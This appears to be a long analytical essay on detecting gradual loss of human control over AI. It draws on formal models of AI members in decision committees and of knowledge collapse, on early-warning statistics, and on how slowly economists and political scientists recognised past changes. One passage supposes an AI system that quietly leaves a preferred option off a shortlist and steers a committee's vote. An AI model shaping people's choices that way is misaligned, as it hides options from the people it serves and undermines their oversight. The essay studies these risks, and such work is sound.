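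Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argue that Bai's intervals are too narrow when breaks are small or moderate. For example, American economic growth became much steadier in the early 1980s, and Hansen estimates that the change came in the third quarter of 1983. Bai's method gives a range from the second to the fourth quarter of that year, while Elliott and Müller's gives one from late 1980 to late 1993. For the weaker break in the growth model itself, their range runs from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011 and excludes the best estimate, the last quarter of 1980. Hansen is unsure whether their intervals are too wide. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, address how to date a break when the analyst does not know how strongly the errors are correlated over time.

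The standard method also treats a slow drift as a sudden jump and dates it too late. If a series was stable for a long time and has since drifted in a straight line, the best-fitting single jump falls about a third of the way into the drift. After three years of decline, the estimated date will be around a year after the true onset, and it will move later as the drift continues. A model with a bend in the trend would do better, but the analyst has to know to use one.

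None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. Adams and MacKay marked the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on their chart of coal mine explosions, but their calculation used only the dates of the explosions. It would take other evidence to show whether the act made mines safer, or whether better ventilation or a shift to less dangerous seams did. The bank has the same problem when its alarm sounds, since less checking and a better AI would both lower the override rate. To tell them apart, the bank could have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of the recommendations that officers accepted. If the reviewers find as many errors as they would have found before the override rate fell, the officers are probably missing more of them.

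## Formal models of a threshold beyond which control cannot be recovered

Even if the bank knew exactly when and why its override rate fell, it would not know how close its loan officers were to the point where they could not regain control. To know that, someone has to specify what people are losing, what keeps the loss going and what would reverse it. In 2026, researchers at RAND did this for group decisions, and economists at MIT did it for shared knowledge. Ecologists and climate scientists have spent longer studying a warning sign that might precede many kinds of threshold.

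### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux build their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any member left. In a bank's five-person credit committee that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition. There are 16 such coalitions, and the ten with exactly three members are minimal.

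The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux also describe three ways AI could erode people's collective power, all of which could affect the credit committee.

Suppose two of the committee's five members retire and the bank does not replace them because an AI system now does most of their work. Two of the remaining three can then make decisions that used to take three people. If only the chair is left, the only minimal coalition is the chair alone. The bank could instead keep all five members and let the AI decide small loans outright. No group on the committee would then be decisive for small loans, but nothing would change for large ones, so an analyst would have to calculate the metrics separately for each kind of decision.

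AI systems can also become voting members. If two join the five people, a majority is four of seven votes. There are now 35 minimal coalitions, and only five consist entirely of people. None of the people has lost a seat, but when they split three to two, the AIs can side with the two and win.

As more AIs join, the share of minimal coalitions that contain only people falls from 100% to 33% with one AI, 14% with two, 1.8% with three and 0.8% with four. It reaches zero with the fifth, because a majority then requires six of the ten votes. If the committee votes on its own membership, this is the point of no return, although the drop from 0.8% to zero would look negligible on a chart. Until then, the five people could expel the AIs by voting unanimously, but afterwards they need at least one AI's vote. The five AIs cannot decide anything alone either.

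### When AI sets the agenda

Suppose the committee again has five human members, and an AI system prepares a shortlist of ways to reduce loan defaults. The bank could ask for larger deposits, shorten its loans, buy new scoring software or hire more staff to check applications. All five members would prefer to hire staff, but the AI leaves that option off the list. They vote four to one for larger deposits. Anyone who counted the votes would find the same ten minimal coalitions as before, all human.

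The count changes if the analyst considers every policy the bank could adopt, not just those on the list. Even a unanimous committee cannot hire the staff unless the AI lists that option, so every decisive coalition consists of the AI and at least three people. This assumes that members cannot add options themselves. If they can, they keep the power to hire the staff, but that power is of little use unless one of them thinks of the option.

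The table gives the metrics for each version of the committee, with the number of all-human coalitions in brackets.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Size of minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 (16) | 10 (10) | 3 |
| Three people | 4 (4) | 3 (3) | 2 |
| Five people and two AIs | 64 (6) | 35 (5) | 4 |
| Five people with an AI shortlist, counting votes | 16 (16) | 10 (10) | 3 |
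| Five people with an AI shortlist, counting all possible policies | 16 (0) | 10 (0) | 4 |

Voting records cannot distinguish the first row from the fourth. A log of the options the AI considered and rejected would help, but it would omit options the AI never generated. To find those, the bank could ask staff to list options for a sample of decisions without seeing the AI's list. The bank could then put a missing option back on the shortlist at randomly chosen meetings and track how often such options win. If the AI is only removing bad ideas, they should rarely win.

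Such a test is slow. If a restored option would win one time in ten, the chance of no wins in 40 trials is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so 40 trials would almost certainly reveal the problem. A committee that meets weekly and restores an option at every fourth meeting would need about three years to run 40 trials.

### The end state and agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive coalition must then include all members of this minimal coalition, so each of those members has a veto. If the minimal coalition has only one member, that member is what social choice theorists call a dictator.

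This condition is a poor measure of human control by itself. A committee of five people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition that is decisive for everything, though no AI is involved. In a committee of five people and six AIs that decides by majority, the AIs can outvote the people on every question, even though there are 462 minimal coalitions and the committee therefore looks very far from the end state. If the six AIs are copies of one model and always agree, they act as a single voter with a majority, and the committee has reached the end state. So the analyst needs to know who is in the coalitions and whose votes are independent.

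The agency audits planned at RAND would complement existing assessments of new AI models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Moon and Boudreaux recommend benchmarks that measure when an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the alternatives people see. They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure.

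An audit of a new model could check whether it tends to leave out options that people would want, but it could not count coalitions, because those depend on how an organisation uses the model. The same system might take meeting minutes at one bank and write the shortlist at another. I would therefore put more weight on another recommendation, that organisations track the composition of their own coalitions over time and check whether they could still restore human decision-making.

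Counting coalitions also leaves out whether their members know enough to use their votes, as the delivery company's managing director no longer did.

### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models that kind of loss. In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People learn both through the same effort. They benefit personally from understanding their own case, but what they add to general knowledge mostly helps others. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, but publishing an explanation of the bug mainly helps other engineers.

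AI advice about the particular case gives people less reason to make the effort. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because someone who understands medicine gets more out of studying a patient. Shared knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

X(t + 1) = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X(t) + λIe(t))]

where X is the precision of shared knowledge (one divided by the variance of its errors), e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much their effort adds to general knowledge, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. Without new effort, X falls because old knowledge goes out of date.

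When AI advice improves, decisions get better and effort falls in the same period, and shared knowledge starts to fall short one period later. People cut their effort only because the advice makes it less worthwhile, so they are better off for the time being.

An extreme example with invented numbers shows how long this can last. Suppose a decision succeeds only if general knowledge and judgment of the particular case are both right. General knowledge is right 95% of the time and people judge the particular case correctly 70% of the time, so 67% of decisions succeed. AI raises the 70% to 95%, which raises the success rate to 91%, and everyone stops learning. Suppose also that the error variance of general knowledge starts at 0.25 and grows by 0.05 a year, and that an error of up to one unit still counts as right. The success rate is then 80% after five years and 71% after ten. It takes a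 little over thirteen years to fall below the 67% from before AI, although general knowledge has been decaying since the first year.

Learning effort would therefore be a leading indicator of this loss, while decision quality would lag badly. Hours of study or posts on public forums might measure this effort. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that links falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow to generative AI. But people may also study less because AI helps them learn the same material faster, so an observer would also need to test what they know.

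### When the loss becomes a trap

In this model, a self-reinforcing collapse of knowledge can occur only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4%. The threshold is 4 because, when X is close to zero, keeping knowledge steady takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. Above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort required, and knowledge keeps falling. Below 4, better AI still reduces shared knowledge, but that knowledge settles at a positive level. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with mandatory training as a case where effort would respond less.

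When the elasticity is above 4 and AI advice is not too accurate, knowledge has a healthy level that sustains itself and a lower tipping level, below which it keeps falling. More accurate advice lowers the healthy level and raises the tipping level until the two meet. If advice becomes more accurate still, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

A regulator could suppress AI advice until knowledge recovers and then permit it again with a cap on its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this works if knowledge is still above the tipping level that applies without AI advice. There are two points of no return, one for a community that keeps using the advice and a later one for a community willing to give it up temporarily. Between them, people can still recover, but they have to give up the advice when it looks most valuable and accept worse decisions until knowledge recovers.

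The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption fits poorly in fields such as mathematics, where AI systems can produce new results and software can check them. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for AI contributions in the model, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. They describe their analysis as purely theoretical and do not estimate the elasticity for any real profession.

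### Slower recovery as a warning sign

The point where the healthy level and the tipping level meet and disappear is a saddle-node bifurcation. Systems near such a point recover more slowly from disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble in a bowl takes longer to roll back after a push as the bowl gets shallower. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed that slower recovery could warn of sudden changes in systems as different as lakes and the climate.

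If random disturbances keep pushing a measure away from its normal level and it returns at a rate r, its variance is σ²/(2r), where σ is the size of the disturbances, and the correlation between measurements a time Δ apart is e^(−rΔ). If r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 a month, the variance doubles and the correlation between consecutive months rises from 0.61 to 0.78. An analyst could see these changes while the average had barely moved, whereas the cumulative-sum test for the bank was designed to detect a shift in the average. However, the changes appear late, because r is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold near a saddle-node bifurcation. When r has halved, three-quarters of the original distance has been covered.

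Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often the method fails. They used data from a simulated population under growing stress, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each data set, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a bifurcation, then simulated 500 series from both. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, rising variance detected 25% of the approaching transitions for the simulated population, but only 5.0% for the water fleas and 5.4% for the ice core, which is no better than chance. Comparing the fit of the two models directly detected 61%, 34% and 100%. These conditions were favourable, however, because the simulated systems had the kind of bifurcation that the method assumes.

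Even the 25% result would be of little use for detecting a rare event. If one institution in a hundred is approaching a threshold, and a test catches 25% of such institutions but raises false alarms for 5% of the rest, only about one alarm in twenty will be correct. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings (2026)* makes the same point about base rates and reports that the method gave no useful warning before honey bee colonies collapsed.

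In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings also question the historical evidence for the method. They simulated a population in a constant environment and picked out 266 runs in which it died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these runs, before the collapse, than in the others, because a population dies out only after an unusually long excursion from its normal size. Someone who studied only the collapses would conclude that the warning signs worked, although nothing had been pushing the population towards a threshold. A historian who looked for warning signs only in institutions that had failed would risk the same mistake.

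### The dispute over the Atlantic

The best-known attempt to predict when a system will cross a threshold using this method concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated with 95% confidence that it would collapse between 2037 and 2109. Scientists have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the estimate relies on sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020. It also assumes that the circulation is approaching a saddle-node bifurcation and that whatever is driving it changes at a steady rate.

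Both the data and the assumptions are in dispute. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, criticised an earlier analysis by Niklas Boers that had found similar warning signs. Observations were sparse before the 1950s, and the measured variance would have risen as coverage improved even if the ocean had not changed. When Chen and Tung took climate models that showed no warning signs and sampled them as unevenly as the historical record, the same apparent signs appeared. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues, including Boers, argued that the uncertainties were too large to predict tipping times from historical data. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse with a known date and found that the statistical signs depended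 on which stretch of data they analysed. They still concluded from a different measure, the transport of fresh water at the Atlantic's southern boundary, that the circulation is heading for a collapse.

Later work has not settled the matter. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found that the circulation weakened but never collapsed completely in 34 climate models, because winds over the Southern Ocean sustained it. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, inferred that the circulation is nearing a tipping point. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that a decline has begun. Even with 150 years of temperature records and well-understood physics, researchers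 still disagree about both the onset of decline and the threshold.

### Could the method work for institutions?

Detecting a slowdown in recovery would require far more data than most institutions have. Suppose a bank's backlog of loan applications normally shrinks by about two-thirds in the three months after a disruption. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for the data needed to detect a rise in variance. By that formula, the bank would need about twenty years of data from before the slowdown and another twenty from after it to show with 95% confidence that recovery had become half as fast. Each period is about 80 times the normal recovery time, and AI systems would have changed many times during the second.

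Because there are many banks, evidence could be gathered faster than it can for ocean currents. Ten independent branches could supply the same evidence in two years instead of twenty. But branches that use the same AI supplier are not independent. The honey bee result is also discouraging, because researchers could compare colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived.

The bigger doubt is whether institutions approach their thresholds in a way the method can detect. Boettiger and Hastings point out that it misses transitions caused by a large shock, by chance or by a rapid change in the underlying conditions. A company that replaces its dispatchers' software over a weekend is an example of rapid change. The credit committee shows no sign of slowing down before the fifth AI joins, because its threshold comes from a voting rule. Other institutions may have no threshold at all, because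 the people in them adapt. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems (2026)* notes that systems that adapt may change gradually instead of tipping, and cites a large review of ecological data in which threshold responses were rarely detectable.

Measuring recovery directly would be more practical. A bank could switch off its AI system for a day every quarter and record how long staff take to clear the backlog and how many mistakes they make. If each drill takes longer than the last, that would suggest the bank's ability to recover is declining, and the bank would not have to wait decades for the variance to rise. The result could still mislead if easier cases came in that day or staff had practised for the drill, and a single day would not show whether they could manage for a year.

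The bank could not locate its threshold from either the drill or the models. The committee's threshold is exact only because its voting rule is written down and the number of AI members is known. Finding the threshold for shared knowledge would require measuring how strongly learning responds to its rewards, how quickly knowledge goes out of date and how much people's effort adds to it. An estimate of 4 for the elasticity, give or take 1, would not even settle whether a self-reinforcing collapse is possible.

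## How fast economists and political scientists recognised past changes

In the invented country, it took five years to get a signal and four more for people to agree on what it meant. Nobody has measured those delays for human control over AI, but economists and political scientists have dated real changes and recorded what they believed at the time. Recessions are the easiest to date, because the figures come out monthly and one committee decides the dates. Economists took years to recognise shifts in productivity growth, and political scientists still disagree about whether democracy has declined worldwide.

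### Recessions

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A decline that is weak on one of these criteria can still count if it is extreme on another, which is why the committee called the collapse of early 2020 a recession although it lasted only two months. The committee looks at six monthly series, including payroll employment and personal income without government transfers, and gives them no fixed weights.

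The NBER committee dates the peak of economic activity, after which a recession begins, and the trough, when it ends. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists every announcement the committee has made since it was created in 1978.

| Peak | Announced | Lag (months) | Trough | Announced | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
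| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

On average, the committee announces peaks a little over seven months after they occur and troughs about fifteen months after. When it announced the peaks of 1990 and 2020, the recessions were already over, and the 2001 recession was in its last month. The committee deliberately waits for the usual data revisions and until it has no doubt that a turning point has occurred. It has never had to change a date it announced.

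The NBER committee did not announce the 2007 peak until December 2008 because the evidence conflicted during the year. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* still gave November 2001 as the latest turning point, though the next recession had begun. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, payroll employment had peaked in December 2007 and fallen every month since, but manufacturing and trade sales did not peak until June 2008. Output measured by spending rose in each of the first two quarters of 2008, while output measured by income, which should in principle be the same, stayed below its level in the third quarter of 2007. The committee announced the recession eleven weeks after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

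In 2020 the economy contracted so steeply that the committee that dates US recessions needed only four months to identify the recession. The monthly employment survey covers the period around the 12th, so the March survey missed most of the collapse. The committee normally gives little weight to weekly claims for unemployment insurance, but these reached unprecedented levels within days of the survey, and the committee used them to fill the gap.

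The economist Claudia Sahm devised a rule that gives up some certainty for speed, so that governments could send out help early in a recession. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* is

S(t) = U(t) − min[U(t − 1), …, U(t − 12)]

where U is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. The rule signals a recession when S reaches 0.50 percentage points. It works early because unemployment often starts rising before activity peaks: in 2007 the rate went from 4.4% in May to 5.0% in December. The rule signalled in the spring of 2008, more than six months before the committee's announcement.

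In July 2024 the rule was triggered again. Unemployment had risen from 4.1% to 4.3% in a month (Fortune, 2024). This took the three-month average to 4.13%, up from a low of 3.60% in the previous year, so S was 0.53. But Sahm did not believe that a recession had begun. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* pointed out that output had grown at annual rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of the year, and that no theory explains why a rise of half a point should mean a recession. The rule is based on a pattern in a small number of past cases.

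Later data supported Sahm's doubts. In Sahm's series, the indicator had fallen to 0.27 by February 2025. It rose to 0.43 that November, still below the threshold, then fell to 0.07 in June 2026. It remained below the threshold in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026), and the NBER has dated no peak since February 2020. The signal was a false alarm. Econbrowser, an economics blog, recalculated the July 2024 figure using the latest data instead of the figures first available for each month and got 0.49, just below the threshold.

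Sahm had warned of the likely cause before the rule triggered. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Wall Street is worrying about the ‘Sahm Rule,’ which predicts recessions* that the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers, which inflated the signal. If four people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one newcomer starts looking for work, the rate rises from 4% to almost 5% although nobody has lost a job. The same composition effect lowered the bank's override rate when it added small, routine loans. In 2001 and 2008, by contrast, the Sahm rule triggered mainly because more people were out of work, according to Econbrowser's *Three Episodes of the Sahm Rule Triggered* (2024).

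### Productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 3% a year in the United States from the late 1940s to 1973, by about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, and then by about 3% again for roughly a decade. These shifts are obvious on a chart today but were hard to see at the time, because growth normally varies from year to year by about as much as the trend had shifted.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, working paper 2004, journal version 2007) collects the estimates economists made at the time. In 1970 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers put long-run growth at 2.8%. It lowered this to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to recognise the full size of the slowdown. Policymakers who had not recognised it overestimated how fast the economy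 could grow and kept interest rates too low, which many economists believe contributed to inflation in the 1970s.

Economists took about as long to recognise the speed-up. It began around 1995, but the Council's estimate stayed between 1.2% and 1.3% until 1999, then jumped to 2.0% in 2000. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder still put the trend at 1.1%, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

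Edge and colleagues found that a simple formula describes this gradual learning well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate).

If growth rose from 1.5% to 3% and stayed there, an economist using this formula would estimate 2.2% after five years. A weight larger than 0.115 would speed up learning but also make the estimate follow every good or bad year.

Even a forecaster who learned faster would have gone wrong in the 1990s, because the early official figures were too low. Statisticians first reported productivity growth of 0.7% for 1996. A year later they put it at 1.3%, then at 2.5%, and by January 2000 at 2.7%. Someone reading the official data in early 1997 would have concluded that productivity was slowing. Part of the upward revision came from changes the government made in late 1999 to how it measured output. The formula gives a trend of 1.0% for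 early 1997 with the data available at the time, and 1.7% with the data as they stood in 2004.

In the 1970s the error was in the other direction. The formula gives 1.4% for early 1980 with the data available then and 1.9% with revised data, so the provisional data made the slowdown look worse than it was and probably helped economists recognise it. Revisions can therefore lengthen or shorten the lag in recognising a change, and nobody can tell in advance which.

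Formal tests do not make the history much clearer. In the 2001 review, Hansen studied manufacturers of durable goods and found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, with weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. *US Labor Productivity*, an example in the manual for the statistics package strucchange, runs two versions of a monitoring test on the same data, starting in 1980. One detects a break in August 1998 and the other in May 2000, two to eight years after the break Hansen found. Both use the data as they stood in 2001, so these dates don't include the delay that revisions cause.

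In the same example, a search of the whole series for breaks gives December 1981 as the best date if one break is allowed, and dates in 1965 and 1991 if two are. A break in 1973, the year of the famous slowdown, appears only when the analyst allows five. A standard criterion for choosing the number of breaks slightly favours none. An analyst with only this series would have had little reason to pick 1973, though the series covers a single sector, whose productivity need not have slowed when the whole economy's did.

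### A faster method, and how it did on a live case

Kahn and Rich (2007), in *Tracking the new economy*, tried to shorten the lag by using more than one data series. In the long run, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked should grow at the same rate as productivity, so a change in trend growth should appear in all three. Their model assumes that trend growth is always either fast or slow, and calculates the probability of each. Applied to the data available at the time, it would have signalled the 1990s speed-up by 1999, about six quarters after the switch, which the model dates to 1997. In an earlier version of the paper, Kahn and Rich (2003) report that productivity data alone were insufficient to identify the changes.

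Adding more data series does not always improve the estimates, however. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich added share prices, which can react much faster than measures of economic activity, and their estimates mostly became more erratic.

The result for 1999 was reconstructed later, since the model did not yet exist. In the model's first live case, it gave warning signs of a return to slow growth from mid-2005, because pay was rising slowly. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards. By November 2006 the probability of the slow state was below 5%, and Kahn and Rich described the episode as a "false alarm".

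After another revision in the summer of 2007, the model gave a high probability that slow growth had returned in 2004. In 2009 productivity seemed to surge, and the model's estimate became less certain again. As late as June 2011 the probability of slow growth was about 0.4. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reported that the August figures then lowered estimated productivity growth over the previous three years by more than half a percentage point, and the probability rose to 0.9. The first useful warning had come within about a year of the slowdown's onset, but a firm conclusion took about seven years.

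Cline, Kahn and Rich (2025) say in *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* that the model detected both shifts within about two years. For the second shift, they show estimates made each August, which move steadily towards slow growth. But these yearly estimates miss November 2006, when the warning had disappeared, and stop in 2008, before the model's results began to waver. A government that followed the model throughout would have changed its mind several times.

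### The dispute over AI and productivity

American productivity growth picked up in 2023, averaging 3.6% a year over the last three quarters, and some commentators credited AI. Cline and colleagues were cautious, and as late as August 2024 their model indicated that the economy was still in a slow-growth state. In September a revision to the national accounts raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and estimated growth in pay and consumption by more. By November the model's probability of a fast-growth state had risen to 41%, mostly because of new estimates for past years, with the shift dated to early 2023.

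They also doubted that AI was responsible, because businesses had only begun to adopt generative AI and supply chains were recovering from the pandemic, which would raise productivity for a while and then stop. However, official statistics may miss much of the value of software and other intangible investment. If this undercounting has grown since 2005, economists could have missed a real speed-up.

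In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and argued that the gains from AI were now visible. A revision had just removed about 400,000 jobs from the official count for 2025, and the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. But in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries published the same month, more than 80% reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

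One strong year of productivity growth is weak evidence of a break when normal variation is as large as the shift in question. If the trend did change in early 2023, economists in late 2026 would probably still be arguing about whether the change was real, because less than four years have passed and they needed about five to recognise the changes of 1973 and 1995. Even if the change is real, someone would have to show that AI caused it, for example by comparing industries that adopted AI early with those that did not. Faster growth would also not show that people had lost control, since a well-supervised AI system can raise output per hour too. Labour's share of income bears more directly on who still has bargaining power.

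### Turning expert judgement into a number

Democratic decline resembles a loss of human control over AI more than a recession does, because the people who lose influence may still vote and attend meetings. Much of the evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that publishes new figures each spring for the previous year.

Some of V-Dem's data are plain facts, such as who has the right to vote. For matters like press censorship or the fairness of elections, the project asks several experts on each country, usually five or more, to choose a category on a short scale, often from 0 to 4. Experts differ in how strict they are, so V-Dem does not simply average their answers. Its statistical model assumes that expert r perceives the true level z with some error e, and chooses category k when

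γ(r, k) < z + e ≤ γ(r, k + 1)

where the γs are that expert's personal cut-off points. The model estimates the cut-offs and the reliability of each expert together with the level for each country and year. It can compare experts on different countries because some of them rate more than one, and because many also rate vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries.

V-Dem then combines the results into an electoral democracy index with five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The index is the simple average of two numbers, the product of the five scores and their weighted average. The weights are one-eighth each for elected officials and suffrage, and one-quarter each for the other three.

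A country that scores 1 for suffrage and elected officials and 0.9 for the other components has an index of 0.83. If friends of the government buy up most of the press and freedom of expression drops to 0.6, the index falls to 0.67, though everyone can still vote and the officials are still elected. Multiplying the components is meant to have this effect, because a vote is worth less to people who cannot find out what the government has done.

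Hungary is the usual example of a country that kept the forms of democracy while losing the substance. After winning the 2010 election, the Fidesz party rewrote the constitution and the electoral law, and government allies came to own much of the media. Elections continued on schedule, and in 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote. Freedom House stopped rating Hungary as free in 2019, and V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy in 2020. These downgrades came nine and ten years after the erosion began, although V-Dem's scores had been falling for most of that time and some legal scholars had objected from the beginning.

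### Did democracy decline, or did the raters become stricter?

Researchers disagree even about whether democracy has declined worldwide. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng replaced expert ratings with more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, whether rulers evade term limits and how many journalists are in prison. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade, although expert scores had fallen over that period.

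Little and Meng consider two explanations. Leaders may have learned to undermine democracy in ways that do not show up in countable facts, or the experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they had read so much about democratic decline. After running simulations, Little and Meng judge a change in the experts to be the simpler explanation, but say they cannot rule out the other.

V-Dem's model cannot easily distinguish a decline in democracy from experts becoming stricter. It corrects for differences between experts, but it assumes that each expert's cut-offs stay the same from year to year. If every expert raised every cut-off by the same amount, the ratings would be exactly the same as if every country had become less democratic by that amount. Adding experts would not help if they all read the same news, because their cut-offs could shift together.

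Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, many of them from V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argue that the objective indicators cover too little of what democracy means. For example, a count of imprisoned journalists can fall because editors have begun to censor themselves. Choosing which facts to count and how to combine them also takes judgement, so these indicators are not fully objective. The team also looked for evidence that V-Dem's experts had become systematically harsher, and found little.

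Knutsen and colleagues make the stronger argument about coverage. Hungary held elections on time and seldom imprisoned journalists, so some of the simplest counts would have missed much of what changed there. But this is evidence of decline in particular countries, which Little and Meng do not deny. Readers who trust neither the experts nor the counts have little other evidence about the global trend.

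The choice of average also matters. In V-Dem's report for 2023, the level of democracy had fallen back to its 1985 level for the average person, but only to its 1998 level for the average country. Much of the difference comes from India, which has about a sixth of the world's people but counts as one country among nearly 180. Both averages are valid, but they measure different things, and a newspaper can report either as "the state of democracy".

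V-Dem could test for drifting standards by giving its experts the same vignettes every year, without telling them which are repeats. If the scores for unchanged descriptions fell, the experts would have become stricter. Experts could also become more lenient, because people who have lived with a decline for ten years may come to regard it as normal. Their ratings would then hide a real loss. This seems the more likely danger when rating human control over AI, since fewer and fewer experts would remember how an office worked before it had AI.

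### Comparing the three records

| | Recessions | Productivity growth | Democratic decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New figures | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Definition | Broadly agreed, and one committee decides | Agreed measure, but no agreed test for a change in trend | Disputed |
| First useful signal | A few months | One to three years, with reversals | A few years, from experts whose standards may drift |
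| Time to broad agreement | 4 to 12 months | About 5 to 7 years | 9 or 10 years for Hungary, none yet for the world |

More frequent figures explain only part of the difference. Productivity figures come out every quarter, yet economists took years to recognise a change because each figure was noisy and statisticians kept revising the old ones. Recessions are easier to recognise because they are large compared with the noise, and jobs, income and sales all fall within months of one another.

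Human control could be measured faster than any of the three. A bank or government office could record every override and every case an employee checked, and have the figures the next morning. But outsiders would seldom see those records, and the public would probably get only yearly figures.

In most other respects, human control is most like democracy. People disagree about what it consists of, its outward forms can remain after it is lost, and the decline would be slow. Anyone who chooses a threshold for the override rate today also has no completed case of lost control to check it against. Sahm could set her threshold at half a percentage point because the United States had been through many recessions, and her rule still gave a false alarm when the labour force changed in an unusual way. Kahn and Rich had two past shifts in productivity to learn from.

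In the invented country, nine years passed between onset and recognition, which looks ordinary compared with these past cases. If its experts had agreed in five to seven years, as economists did about productivity, three years of repairs would have finished eight to ten years after the onset, just in time. If they had taken as long as Hungary's reclassification took, the repairs would have finished two or three years late.

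An official body could shorten the argument over whether human control is eroding by judging the same data series against a published definition every few months, as the NBER's committee does for recessions. Such a body takes a long time to gain authority. The NBER published its first recession dates in 1929, and the US Department of Commerce did not start including them in its monthly report until 1961.

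## Historians' disputes over when past transitions began

Historians still differ by decades over when the Roman Republic ended, two thousand years later, whereas the committee that dates American recessions has always taken less than two years. Historians also disagree about when the Western Roman Empire fell and when the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. All three changes took generations and, as in gradual disempowerment, many institutions looked much the same throughout.

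### The end of the Roman Republic

Under the Republic, Roman citizens elected officials every year, and most offices had at least two holders who could block each other. The Senate, a council mainly of former officials, guided policy. By the end of the first century BC, one man, Augustus, controlled most of the army and had no serious rivals. Mary Beard and Michael Crawford, quoted in Harriet Flower's *Roman Republics* (2010), write that no historian, ancient or modern, would question this outline. It is harder to date the change from the Republic to rule by one man.

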